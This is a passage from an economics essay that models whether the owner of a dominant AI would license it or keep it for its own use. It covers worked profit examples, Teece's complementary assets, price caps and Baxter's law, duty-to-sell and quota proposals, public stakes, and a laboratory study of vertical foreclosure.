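| 30 | 1,111 | 1,078 | 1,211 | License for a royalty |
| 10 | 2,025 | 1,800 | Less than 2,025 if the rival sells anything | Keep |
| 10, with each firm limited to 20 units | 1,200 | 1,900 | 1,713 | License for a fixed fee |

Colombo, Filippini and Sen (2020), in *Licensing with capacity constraint*, prove a general version of this result for a capacity limit that applies only to the owner. An owner that can combine a fee with a royalty licenses a drastic innovation if its own capacity is below the output a monopolist would choose (45 units in the example), and keeps it otherwise. They also explain that a tight limit makes a fixed fee better than a royalty because an owner with little output of its own has little to lose from a more efficient rival,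 so it behaves more like an inventor without a factory.

An owner gains less from licensing as its own capacity grows. If only the owner's capacity is limited, the best licence earns it 725 more than not licensing when it can make 20 units, 350 more when it can make 30, and only 25 more when it can make 40. An owner that could supply nearly the whole market might well decide that a gain of 25 wasn't worth the risk of a leak.

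For an AI's owner, the limit could be a shortage of chips, as the argument about dividing them between customers and internal uses suggested. It could also be the lack of a permit to sell medicines or insurance, or of customers who trust the owner enough to buy from it. Whether the owner has these assets also affects the price of a licence. Suppose that only one firm has a permit to sell in some market, and its unit cost is 60. As a monopolist it sells 20 units at 80 and earns 400. With the AI it could earn 2,025, so it would pay up to 1,625 for a licence. If the owner also obtained a permit, it could drive the firm out and earn the whole 2,025, or threaten to do so and charge up to 2,025 for the licence. An AI that enables its owner to enter other markets can therefore increase the owner's income even if the owner never enters them.

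### Complementary assets

The economist David Teece uses the term complementary assets for the other things an inventor needs, such as manufacturing, marketing, distribution and support after the sale. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, his revision of a paper first published in 1986, distinguishes generic assets, which serve many products, from specialised ones. Ordinary machinery can make a new running shoe, for example, but Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair facilities. Teece calls an asset cospecialised when it and the innovation depend on each other, as Mazda's repair facilities and engine did.

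Teece's main example of an inventor without the right assets is the British company EMI, which developed the CAT scanner, a machine that produces cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed extensive training and servicing to use it, which EMI was poorly equipped to provide. Competitors could also take the machine apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had reputations for good service. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover. Teece thinks EMI should have formed a partnership with a company such as Siemens.

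Teece argues that whether an inventor should license depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on the assets the inventor lacks. If the invention is well protected and many firms can supply those assets, the inventor can safely license the invention or contract for what it needs. If the invention is easy to copy and the assets are specialised, the inventor should try to own the most important ones, because a partner could learn the technology and become a better-placed competitor.

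Chips are fairly generic, since the same processor can run different companies' models, so an owner can often rent them without licensing its AI. A network of hospitals for clinical trials is more specialised. If the AI were also easy to distil, an owner following Teece's advice would try to buy such a network rather than license the AI to the company that owns the network. Teece points out that an inventor may be able to buy these assets before announcing the invention, while they are still cheap. An owner that expected its AI to make certain factories much more valuable would therefore have a reason to keep the AI secret until it had bought them.

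Some licensors can protect themselves by supplying something the licensee can't copy. In the petrochemical industry, a licensee often depends on the inventor for a catalyst, because analysing the catalyst's structure doesn't reveal how to make it. If the licensee breaks the contract, the inventor can stop the supply and perhaps shut down the plant. An AI's owner could promise licensees regular updates, but this would give it less control than the catalyst's inventor has. A licensee's copy of the weights would still work without updates, and the licensee would be at a disadvantage only once others were using better versions.

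Governments control some complementary assets. Teece mentions foreign governments that force an inventor to license to local firms by closing their markets to it, and then make those firms bargain as a group. In the example with a 20-unit limit, the owner earns 1,200 by keeping the AI and 1,000 from its own sales if it licenses, so it would accept any fee above 200. The rival would pay up to 900, but a government that negotiated for the licensees could try to bring the fee down towards 200.

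These limits would disappear if the AI could supply the missing assets itself, for example by designing factories, operating the robots that build them or winning over customers. With unlimited capacity, the owner in the example earns 2,025 by keeping the AI, compared with 1,900 from licensing under the limit. The extra capacity is therefore worth only 125 to an owner that can license, but 825 to one that can't. Licensing would often be cheaper than building an industry, unless the AI made building very cheap. Building would also take time and require government permits, which the AI can't issue.

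### Selling information or trading on it

Financial markets are the clearest case of information that loses value when more people use it. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* gives the rule that doubling the number of firms with a trading edge halves the edge's total value. A simple model shows when this is roughly true.

Suppose a share is worth $10 more than its price, and only one trader knows this. Every 1,000 shares that informed traders buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for all their shares. If the trader bought 10,000 shares, the price would rise by $10 and the profit would be zero. The trader does best by buying 5,000, which leaves a gain of $5 per share and a profit of $25,000.

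With two informed traders, each ignores how its own purchases reduce the other's profit. Each buys about 3,333 shares, so the remaining gain is only $3.33 per share. They earn about $11,100 each, or $22,200 together. With ten traders, the total falls to about $8,300. Together, *n* traders earn 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of what one would earn alone. For large *n* this is close to 4/*n*, so doubling the number of traders halves the total, as the essay says. But adding a second trader to the first reduces the total by only 11%.

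Licensing the drastic improvement above also reduced combined profit by 11%, from 2,025 to 1,800. The percentage is the same because the traders compete in buying shares just as the firms competed in selling a product. A trader with enough capital to buy as many shares as it wants does better to keep the information, since a second trader would pay at most $11,100 for it and the first would lose $13,900 of its own profit. A trader with little capital is like an owner with a small factory. If it can buy only 1,000 shares, it earns $9,000 alone. If it sells the information to four others with the same limit, the five of them buy 5,000 shares and earn the full $25,000, and the seller could receive nearly all of it.

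A trader can also let others profit from information without revealing it. Admati and Pfleiderer (1990), in *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information*, compare selling the information itself with selling shares in a portfolio based on it. When traders are identical and prices are linear, a direct sale lets the seller capture as much as possible of the buyers' gains, while the portfolio gives the seller more control over how the information is used. In their example, a fund manager could buy exactly 5,000 shares for all the fund's investors, whereas two buyers of the information would together buy 6,667. They find that the better method depends on how much market prices reveal, since every informed purchase moves the price and outsiders may learn some of the information from it.

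An AI's owner could make a similar compromise by letting outsiders invest in its own businesses. The investors would supply capital and share the profits, but the owner would still keep its AI.

An owner could also sell a weaker product. *Information Sales and Strategic Trading* (García and Sangiorgi, 2011) finds that a seller of financial information should sell either very imprecise information to as many traders as possible or very precise information to a few. Selling widely is better when spreading risk among many traders matters more than the competition between them. This resembles the choice between selling a weaker model to the public and selling a few customers exclusive access to the best one, although most AI users aren't trading against each other.

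### A licence that shortens the lead

The example assumed that rivals learn nothing from the licensed technology. If licensing helps rivals catch up sooner, the licence fees have to make up for the years of advantage that the owner loses.

Suppose that the lead would last *T* years if the owner kept the AI, and that a licence would end it *x* years earlier. Each year the owner earns *K* by keeping the AI, *L* by licensing it, and *Z* once the rival can use a copy without paying. Licensing then pays if

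(*L* − *K*) × *T* > (*L* − *Z*) × *x*.

The left side is what the licence would add if nothing leaked, and the right side is what the leak costs. Both examples here assume a lead that would last five years without a leak. With the small improvement, *K* is 400, *L* is 500 and *Z* is about 278, so licensing earns at least as much as keeping if the leak shortens the lead by no more than two and a quarter years. With the drastic improvement and the 20-unit limit, *K* is 1,200, *L* is 1,900 and *Z* is 1,000, so that threshold rises to almost four years. Without the limit, licensing the drastic improvement earns less than keeping it even if nothing leaks.

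In these figures, profits are the same every year. If the owner can use the AI to improve it, the later years of a lead may be worth much more than the early ones. If all profits from the small improvement double each year, keeping the AI for five years earns 12,400. Licensing it earns only about 11,900 if the lead ends one year early, because more than half of the five years' profit comes in the last year. A developer that expects rapid improvement would therefore demand a much higher price for the same leak.

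*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. In the paper's economic model, a developer sells access to its AI to a company that builds an application on it. The developer knows that a competitor's AI will arrive later. Documentation, tools and rights help the customer adapt the first AI, but they also make it easier to switch to the second. However, the customer's experience with the first AI is less useful with another, which gives the customer a reason to stay.

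If this experience matters little, the developer shares everything and charges a high fee until the customer leaves. If it matters more, the developer keeps the fee high but shares less. If it matters a great deal, the developer lowers the fee and shares more, so that the customer uses the AI heavily and becomes attached to it. In this model, the risk of helping a competitor affects the terms of sale but doesn't make the developer withdraw its AI.

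In the main version of the model, the developer can't build the application itself. Xu and colleagues also consider a merger between the developer and its customer, which is closer to the case of an owner keeping its AI. The merger increases their joint profit if experience matters enough, but can reduce it otherwise, because the merged company commits to its own AI model even if the competitor's would be cheaper to adapt. The owner of a dominant AI would have less reason to worry about this commitment, since no competitor's AI could match its own.

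### What the models leave out

The owners in these models want only profit. An owner that wants power might give up profit to keep others from having the AI. In the example with the 20-unit limit, licensing earns up to 700 more than keeping, so an owner that valued its exclusive position at more than 700 would refuse even the best offer. A government could offer such an owner more, but perhaps no price would be high enough if the owner expects the AI to give it control over the government.

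The models also assume that the state does not seize the owner's property. Suppose the state might seize the AI without compensation if the unconstrained owner of the drastic improvement keeps it, but not if the owner licenses it. Keeping the AI earns 2,025 and licensing it earns 1,800, so a risk of seizure above 11% makes licensing more profitable. The same risk could instead lead the owner to hide what its AI can do, an option the models don't include.

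Several owners of similar AIs can't exclude everyone else as easily as a single owner can. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, observe that established firms in technology industries often license to potential competitors. Extending the example shows why this can make sense. Suppose that two firms already produce at a cost of 10, while a third can only produce at 60. The two earn 900 each, and the third sells nothing. If one of them licenses the third firm, all three earn about 506 from their sales. The licensor can also charge a fee of up to 506, which brings its total to about 1,012, while the other owner loses nearly 400. Each owner therefore has a reason to license before the other does, even though the improvement is drastic.

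Finally, the worked example concerns an existing product. An AI might instead create products that nobody sells today, in which case there would be no rival with an old method to drive out. Arrow thought the economics of new products were not very different, because an inventor could still collect the monopoly profit as a royalty from competing producers. However, one AI could open hundreds of markets at once, more than its owner could supply with its own factories and staff. Licensing would then cost the owner little in the markets it couldn't enter itself, but setting a price would be difficult because neither the owner nor the licensees would know in advance which markets the AI would create.

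## How supervision changes the owner's choice

In the licensing examples, the owner and its licensees could agree on any price. A government that supervised the licences would probably regulate the price too, since customers of a dominant AI have no other supplier. But the less the owner can charge, the more attractive it becomes to keep the AI for its own use, so a rule meant to make the AI cheap could lead the owner not to license it.

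### Price caps and Baxter's law

Baxter's law describes this effect in regulated industries such as telephone networks. If a government caps a monopolist's price in one market, the monopolist tries to recover the lost profit in a related, uncapped market by favouring its own business there over competitors that need its product. The law is named after William Baxter, the US antitrust official who in 1982 settled the case that broke up the telephone company AT&T.

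Suppose customers will pay $100 for a piece of research that requires the AI. An independent laboratory would spend $30 on the rest of the work, while the AI's owner would spend $50 because it knows the field less well. Without a price cap, the owner can charge laboratories $70 for access. It would earn only $50 by doing the research itself, so it sells access. If a regulator caps the access price at $20, the owner still earns $50 from its own research but only $20 from a laboratory's, so it stops selling access. Customers still pay $100, and the research now costs $20 more.

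The regulator could require the owner to serve the laboratories at $20. The owner might then comply but give them slow or unreliable service, so that their customers switch to the owner.

Economists of the Chicago school argue that a monopolist can take its profit only once. Customers will pay at most $100 for the finished research, whoever does it. An owner that charges $70 for access therefore gains nothing by taking over the laboratories' work, unless it can do that work for less than $30. In that case the takeover saves money, and the government has no reason to prevent it. Baxter's law is an exception because the cap stops the owner from collecting its profit through the access price.

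In the licensing example with limited capacity, where each firm could make only 20 units, the owner earned 1,200 by keeping the AI, or 1,000 plus a fee of up to 900 by licensing it. With a fee cap of 300, licensing is still more profitable, earning 1,300. With any cap below 200, the owner keeps the AI, and customers pay 70 for the product instead of 60.

A cap on the licence fee that works one year may fail the next. If the owner's capacity grows to 30 units while the rival's stays at 20, the owner earns 1,650 by keeping the AI and 1,200 from its own sales if it licenses. The lowest fee it will accept rises from 200 to 450, so a cap of 300 now makes it withdraw the licence. If an AI owner kept buying chips, the regulator would have to revise the cap repeatedly, using figures the owner supplies.

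Royalties have a similar minimum. When the AI cut the unit cost only from 60 to 50 and neither firm had a capacity limit, the owner did best by licensing it at a royalty of 10 per unit, but would keep the AI if a regulator capped the royalty below about 5.

Supervision can have the same effect without any price rule. Suppose tests, audits and delays cost the owner of the capacity-limited AI 800. If only an owner that licenses bears this cost, licensing earns at most 1,100, which is less than the 1,200 from keeping the AI, so the owner keeps it. If an owner that uses the AI internally bears the same cost, keeping it earns only 400 and the owner licenses. Kwon and Casper find that AI rules impose obligations mainly when a system leaves the company. Such rules are a problem for safety, and they can also lead an owner to keep its AI rather than license it.

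### Sellers that can't limit their own licences

The Chicago argument also assumes that a seller can commit to a fixed number of licences. In 1990, the economists Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole showed that a seller that can't make this commitment gains by going into its customers' business.

In the earlier example of an inventor without a factory, an exclusive licence for the drastic improvement is worth 2,025 to either of two firms. But once one firm has bought it, the other will pay up to 900 for a second licence, and the inventor has no reason to refuse. The first firm expects this and offers only 900, so the inventor collects 1,800. With ten firms, the total falls to about 670. If the inventor produces the goods itself, every licence it sold would reduce its own profit, so it sells none and earns 2,025.

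A public authority could solve this problem by registering every licence and refusing to approve more than an agreed number. Licence buyers could then rely on the owner's promise, and the owner would have less reason to keep the AI. Customers wouldn't necessarily benefit, because they would pay 55 if one firm held the only licence and 40 if two firms competed. An authority that wants both licensing and low prices has to give the owner some other reason to license.

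Keeping the AI isn't always worse for customers, though. Suppose only one firm can turn the AI into a product, and the inventor charges it a fee per unit. The inventor earns the most by charging 45 on top of the production cost of 10. The firm then adds its own markup and sells at 77.50. A merged company would charge 55 and earn 2,025, compared with about 1,519 for the two separate companies combined.

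Xu and colleagues find a similar benefit in their model of an AI developer and its customer. A merged company has no fee between its two halves, so it adapts the AI more thoroughly. If experience with that particular AI matters enough, both consumers and the companies gain from the merger. But the model has only one customer, so it doesn't show what happens when an owner shuts out several competing customers.

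### Selling a worse service

An owner can also sell access but give its customers worse service than it gives itself. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models this choice for one provider that sells access to its AI and also runs its own application, which competes with applications that independent developers build on the same AI. Each application's quality depends partly on its developer's work and partly on the service it gets from the provider, including speed, reliability, the length of text the AI can handle and access to new features.

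The provider first sets the access price and the quality of service for itself and for the other developers. These developers see the terms and decide whether to enter the market. Those that enter choose how much work to put into their applications and what to charge, and then consumers pick an application. Poor service makes a developer's application worse and also reduces the developer's incentive to improve it, because fewer customers will use it.

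The provider gives its rivals a worse service than its own application gets if

*α* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) > *p* × *ρ* × *η* / *q*.

The left side measures what the provider earns from consumers who switch to its application when it improves and the others get worse. There, *α* is the share of an application's quality that depends on the AI service, *m* is the provider's profit margin on its own application, *S* is that application's market share, and *s* is each rival's market share. The right side measures the access fees that the provider loses when developers stay away. There, *p* is the access price, *ρ* is the probability that a developer enters, *η* is how strongly entry responds to service quality, and *q* is the quality that rivals receive.

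Suppose that slowing the service would earn the provider's own application an extra $5 million but drive away developers who pay $8 million in fees. The provider would leave the service alone. But if a regulator halved the access price and the same developers would leave, the provider would lose only $4 million in fees, so slowing the service would become profitable, as Baxter's law predicts. In Besanson's model, the provider sets the price itself, and a higher price narrows the gap in quality. A cap that lowered the price would therefore widen the gap.

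The gap also widens if the provider earns a higher margin on its own application or if applications depend more on the AI. It narrows if developers leave more readily or if high-quality service is expensive to provide. Besanson adds that a provider may treat developers equally at first, then let the service deteriorate once switching would be expensive for them. If a developer could earn $10 million with another AI but would have to spend $4 million to switch, the provider can worsen the service until the developer earns only $6 million.

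In the formula, the owner never reduces the quality of its rivals' service to zero, because the loss of fees grows without limit as quality approaches zero. The formula therefore describes an owner that sells a bad service, not one that refuses to sell. An extension of the model comes closer to describing an owner that keeps its AI. In it, the owner has two AI models and lets only some customers use the better one, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. An owner that excluded all customers would be keeping its best AI. Besanson finds that the owner gains more from this restriction when the better model is further ahead and when the owner excludes more customers.

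This result is weaker than it looks because the proof counts the consumers who move to the provider's application but not the fees that the excluded customers would have paid for the better model. It also assumes that these customers provide most of the provider's access revenue and keep paying for the weaker model. A provider that depends on access fees might lose more by withholding its best model than it would gain from having fewer competitors.

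Besanson calls the numerical results illustrative. In them, the gap in service quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. The stated inputs don't reproduce these figures. The gap should equal the left side of the condition minus the right side, divided by a cost parameter that Besanson sets to 1. With Google's assumed margin of 0.40, an *α* of 0.80 and 20 equal rivals, the gap can't exceed about 0.08 at any market share. The reasoning about Anthropic doesn't depend on these numbers. The company was earning about 80% of its revenue from businesses and developers, so driving them away to help its consumer application would have cost it more than it gained.

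The model also has only one supplier, which is realistic for a dominant AI. Developers would have nowhere else to go, so the provider would lose few fees by treating them badly. Today, by contrast, developers who get poor service from Anthropic can move to OpenAI or Google. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that they can also use a cheap Chinese model with published weights.

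### A duty to sell

The most direct remedy is to forbid the owner from keeping the AI to itself. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes making AI companies sell any model they use internally, with a third party verifying that they comply, but doesn't mention a price. Without a price rule, an owner in the capacity-limited example could obey the law and still avoid sharing the AI by asking for a fee of 901, slightly more than the rival would pay.

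A regulator could avoid this by setting the fee between 200 and 900, because both firms would then prefer a licence to none. If neither firm had a capacity limit, no such fee would exist. The owner would earn 2,025 by keeping the AI and 900 from its own sales if it licensed, so it would demand at least 1,125, but the rival would pay at most 900. The government would have to force the owner to license the AI against its interest or add at least 225 from public funds. Customers would gain about 788 from the lower price, so the subsidy could be good value.

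The government would have to attach conditions to the subsidy. In Xu and colleagues' model, a small subsidy for customers' use of an AI can lead the developer to share less documentation and raise its fee by more than the subsidy, so customers end up paying more than before.

They also find that a duty to share can backfire. Suppose the law requires a developer to publish everything that helps customers adapt its AI. Some of this information also makes it easier to switch to a competitor's AI. A developer that had charged a low fee to keep a customer for the long term may now expect the customer to leave anyway, and charge a high fee in the meantime. The customer may then adapt the AI less than before, even though adapting it has become easier. This can happen only if there is a competitor worth switching to, so it matters more for today's companies than for the owner of a dominant AI.

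A duty to sell also has to specify what the owner must sell. Staff at AI companies often use versions of a model without the safeguards that customers get, and an owner could offer the public a version that refused the most profitable tasks. It could also sell the full model but accept only a few requests a day. The verifier would therefore need to check that the model was on sale, and also compare the version sold to the public with the one the owner uses, including the computing power behind each.

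### The safety objection

Some models may be too dangerous to sell. Besanson weighs this danger against the benefits of access by subtracting the harm an unrestricted release would cause from the market gains. In the capacity-limited example, licensing makes the two firms and their customers better off by a total of 1,050. If a licence also created a 1% chance of a disaster worth more than 105,000, the public would be better off if the owner kept the AI.

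Cotra's rule would make the developer of such a model choose between selling it and not using it at all. That could help by discouraging a company from using internally what it considers too dangerous for others. But safety researchers need to use a model to find out what is wrong with it, so the rule would need an exception for testing, which a company could easily stretch to cover other work.

Access to a leading model also helps competitors, who can distil it or use it in their own research. Cotra accepts that keeping several companies at the same level is "in tension with" preventing AI from escaping human control, because a closer race leaves each company less time for safety work. She is discussing deliberate efforts to equalise the companies, but a duty to sell could have some of the same effect.

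It can be hard for a regulator to tell why an owner is keeping its AI, because an owner that does so for profit can also claim to be protecting the public. Besanson's test would require a company that restricts a model to publish its reasons in advance, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need for it, including competitors, and state the technical conditions under which it will release the model more widely. A company mainly worried about misuse should be able to meet these requirements. But an honest developer of a very powerful AI might be unable to say what would make it safe, and would then find them harder to meet.

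### Equal treatment

Equal-treatment rules restrict an owner less than a duty to sell does. Brookings recommends a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, an idea from a report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. AI companies now reserve the right to refuse service to competitors. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build a competing product, and in 2025 the company cut off Windsurf's access when OpenAI was about to buy the coding start-up. Brookings doubts that current US antitrust law would prevent such refusals, because even a monopolist is often allowed to refuse to deal with a competitor.

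Besanson's proposal is more detailed. In addition to the conditions on restricted models, a provider would have to offer fair and non-discriminatory terms, keep records of how its assistant chooses between the provider's tools and other companies', and give outside developers roughly the same quality of service as its own applications. Auditors would check service quality by sending identical requests through the provider's application and its API and comparing speed, errors and limits. The rule would allow a small gap because some differences would have innocent causes, such as the hidden instructions an application adds to each request.

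These rules work best on an owner that already has customers. They compare the provider's treatment of one customer with its treatment of another customer or of its own application, and an owner that turns everyone away treats all outsiders equally. Besanson would apply the rules only where outsiders depend heavily on the provider's AI and would find it costly to switch, so they would not cover an AI that has never been for sale, because nobody depends on it.

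Requiring the owner to treat similar customers equally can even make keeping the AI more attractive. Suppose an owner would gladly license its best model to hospitals but not to rival drug companies. If a regulator decides that the two are similar customers, the owner has to serve both or neither, and it may choose to keep the model to itself.

### Operating licences and compute quotas

A government could instead require a licence to train or run powerful AI at all. An essay in Common Dreams proposes that the US Congress forbid AI developers to sell shares to the public without a federal licence. To get one, a developer would need independent tests before deployment and enough insurance to compensate victims. The licensing authority could also order it to pause training or deployment. The essay compares this with nuclear power, which Congress opened to private companies in 1954 only under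 federal licence.

Such a licence could cover an owner that keeps its AI, because the authority could stop the AI's training as well as its release. The essay's version also applies to companies that have already sold shares. But a private owner could avoid it by never selling shares, and might not need outside investment if it earned enough from using its AI.

The power to pause an AI doesn't transfer it to anyone else, but the authority could use the threat of a pause to demand that the owner share it. For example, it could renew the licence only if the owner let other firms produce the AI. The threat would be credible as long as the public could do without the AI. It would be less credible if hospitals and the army had come to rely on the AI, because a pause would hurt them as well as the owner.

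Quotas on computing power would leave the owner less for its own use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, proposes in Townhall that each leading developer commit at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans. He cites an estimate that developers now spend less than 40% on running their models for any purpose. The outside evaluators whom the companies have agreed to admit would check compliance.

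A quota has an advantage over a price cap because it makes keeping the AI less profitable without making sales less profitable. In the licensing example where only the owner's capacity was limited, an owner able to make 40 units gained 25 from the best licence, while an owner able to make 20 gained 725. A quota that halved how much the owner could make itself would therefore give it a much stronger reason to license.

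Thayer wants to slow down AI that improves itself, and his quota has weaknesses as a way of sharing. An owner could fill the 75% with customers of an older model and use its newest one in the other 25%, which might be enough for trading or research. It could also argue that designing drugs with its own AI serves ordinary Americans. To prevent both, the quota would have to apply to each model and define an outside user as someone who decides what the AI works on.

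### Public stakes

A public share in the owner's profits would spread the money without necessarily changing who can use the AI. Suppose the government takes half of all profit and has no say in decisions. The owner then loses the same proportion of its profit whether it licenses the AI or keeps it, so the more profitable choice stays the same. In the capacity-limited example, the owner is left with 950 from licensing and 600 from keeping, so it still licenses. Without the capacity limit, it still keeps the AI, because half of the 2,025 from keeping is more than half of the 1,800 from licensing.

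In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the government an active stake in AI companies. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, payable in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, so the public would own half of it. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000.

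A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote these shares and choose directors for each company's board. The directors would promote goals such as worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, even where these conflicted with the company's financial interests. They might press an owner to license its AI, or to withhold it because it threatened jobs. But half of the votes can block a proposal, not pass one, so the commission would need support from private shareholders to make a company share its AI. The bill is best suited to provide what Sanders says he wants the public to have, "the ability to stand up and say no" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

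The bill could even encourage the owner to keep its AI. It would require a company with both AI and other businesses to separate them, and would give the public half of the AI business only. Suppose the separated AI business lets a drug company with the same private shareholders use its AI for almost nothing. All the profit from keeping the AI would then go to the drug company, in which the public has no share. If the AI business also licensed the AI to a rival, the public would get half of the licence fee but still no share of the drug company's own sales. In the capacity-limited example, licensing at the full fee of 900 would still pay better than keeping the AI, but the lowest fee worth accepting would rise from 200 to 400.

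| Public stake | Private owners' profit from keeping | Private owners' profit from licensing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Half of all profit | 600 | 950 |
| Half of the AI business only, with the AI used by a separate company | 1,200 | 1,450 |

The commission's directors could object to such a deal, and tax authorities have experience with companies that sell to their affiliates at artificial prices. But finding the right price is much harder for an AI that nobody else can buy. An owner that had never sold access might also claim it was below the $200 million threshold.

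Supporters have had to defend collecting a tax in shares. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restock its oyster beds. Sanders's bill has almost no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The article also notes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, caps its stake in any public company at 10%.

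Milder versions have better prospects. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that President Trump has discussed stakes that companies would give voluntarily. His administration had already sought shares in more than 20 companies in various industries, according to the Cato Institute (2026). OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5% of its shares, worth about $43 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) interprets the offer as a payment to avoid political attacks. If so, the government would be accepting shares in exchange for restraint as a regulator, and a company might use such a deal to keep its AI.

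In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions two designs that separate money from control. Non-voting shares would give citizens part of the profit but no influence, like the passive stake in the example. A "golden share" would let the government veto decisions that threatened public safety. That veto could stop a dangerous release but couldn't make an unwilling owner license its AI.

Any stake also gives the government a financial interest in the owner's monopoly. If the government held half of a company that earned 2,025 by keeping its AI and 1,800 by licensing it, forcing the company to license would cost the treasury 112.5. American Action Forum warns that companies could use the government's place on their boards to get rules that keep out new competitors. It adds that directors with the same official goals would sit on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission from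 coordinating competitors' conduct, but this seems hard to enforce when all the directors have the same instructions.

### Nationalisation

Nationalisation changes the owner but not the profits from each choice. A government that wanted the most revenue from the drastic improvement without a capacity limit would keep it, as a company would, because keeping it earns 2,025 and licensing it earns 1,800. A government that also counted its citizens' gains as customers would license it, since they would save about 788 and the treasury would lose only 225. The choice depends on what the officials in charge want. Officials who want power over their opponents have the same reason to keep the AI as a company that wants power.

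David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI until earlier in 2026, objects to public ownership mainly for this reason. He fears that a "central government AI" would let officials monitor citizens, rewrite history and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). His warning is a good argument against giving the government exclusive control of a dominant AI, but a weaker one against licensed production, in which several firms would run the AI and the government would only supervise them. It also doesn't explain why a company with exclusive control would be safer, except that a government could still restrain the company.

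Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), groups outright state ownership ("hard" nationalisation) with public stakes or profit-sharing ("soft" nationalisation) because both let officials decide which companies and technologies deserve support. His economic argument is that competing companies discover what works by trying different things, and a central plan would end that search. This is persuasive while several developers have similar models. Once one owner has a dominant AI, however, there is little competition among developers left to protect, and the experiments would have to come from firms that use the AI, which they can do only if the owner gives them access.

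Thierer prefers taxes and regulations that apply to every industry. A tax on all profits, like a passive stake, would take the same proportion of profits whether the owner licensed its AI or kept it. The revenue could pay for public services or support people who lose their jobs, but the owner would still decide who else could use the AI.

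## Experiments, war games and interviews with researchers

The economic models assume that owners care only about profit and calculate correctly. Economists have tested one of these models by paying students to trade with each other. Other researchers have watched people play the roles of AI companies and governments in a simulated race, or asked AI researchers what they expect the leading companies to do.

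### Suppliers in the laboratory

*Vertical foreclosure in experimental markets* (Martin, Normann and Snyder, 2001) tested Hart and Tirole's theory about sellers that can't commit to limiting their sales. Ninety-nine economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin played suppliers and retailers for ten rounds and earned about $12 each.

A supplier produced an input at no cost. It offered each retailer a number of units for a lump sum, and the retailer could only accept or refuse. Each unit of input became one unit of the final product. If the retailers sold two units in total, the price was 50 points each. It fell to 30 each for three units and 18 each for four. Total profit was highest, at 100 points, when the retailers sold two units between them.

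With two separate retailers, the supplier could try to collect the 100 points by selling each of them one unit for just under 50. But it could then secretly offer one of them a second unit. That retailer would take in 60 points from two units instead of 50 from one, while the other would get only 30 for a unit that had cost it nearly 50. A retailer that expects this won't pay nearly 50. In the standard version of the theory, a supplier that makes secret offers ends up selling four units for a total of 72 points.

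The experiment compared suppliers that owned one of the two retailers with suppliers that owned neither. Some of the separate suppliers made public offers, which both retailers could see, and others made secret ones. The table gives results for the last five rounds, when the students had some practice.

| Version | Predicted total profit | Average total profit | Markets that sold exactly two units | Supplier's share of profit |
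|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier owns a retailer | 100 | 94 | 71% | 96% |
| Separate, public offers | 100 | 86 | 73% | 66% |
| Separate, secret offers, new partners each round | 72 | 70 | 36% | 76% |
| Separate, secret offers, same partners throughout | No prediction | 75 | 31% | 64% |

Suppliers that made secret offers restricted supply less often than it appears from the table, because in some markets they offered more than two units and a retailer refused. When suppliers faced new retailers each round, they offered exactly two units in about 29% of markets with secret offers, compared with 80% with public offers. Dealing with the same retailers for all ten rounds made no significant difference, so there was little sign that suppliers built a reputation for restraint.

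A supplier that owned one retailer usually shut out the other. It made the outside retailer no offer in 9% of markets, and most of its offers elsewhere were so expensive that the retailer would have lost money by accepting. The outside retailer had nothing to sell in about 69% of markets and earned an average of 4% of the total profit.

The theory was less accurate about how the players would divide the profit. It predicts that the supplier gets all of it in every version, but suppliers that didn't own a retailer got only two-thirds to three-quarters, partly because retailers rejected offers that left them too little. Martin and colleagues conclude that owning a retailer helps a supplier mainly by strengthening its bargaining position, since making offers public restricted output just as well as owning a retailer did.

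The licensing examples left out this reason for an owner to keep its AI. In the example with the small improvement, the owner earned 400 by keeping the AI and up to 456 by licensing it for a fixed fee, because the licence was worth 178 to the rival. If the rival held out as the students did and paid only two-thirds of that, the owner would earn about 396 by licensing, slightly less than by keeping the AI.

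On the other hand, some retailers trusted suppliers more than the standard theory assumes. A retailer that pays 40 for one unit makes a profit if its competitor also has one unit, but a loss if the competitor has two. When offers were secret, retailers accepted two-thirds of the 27 single-unit offers priced between 30 and 50. Many apparently assumed that their competitor had received the same offer, though this was true in only 37% of cases. In the paper's extended model, the supplier can earn the full monopoly profit if one-sixth of retailers think this way. An owner that licensed its AI in secret might therefore do better than Hart and Tirole's theory predicts.

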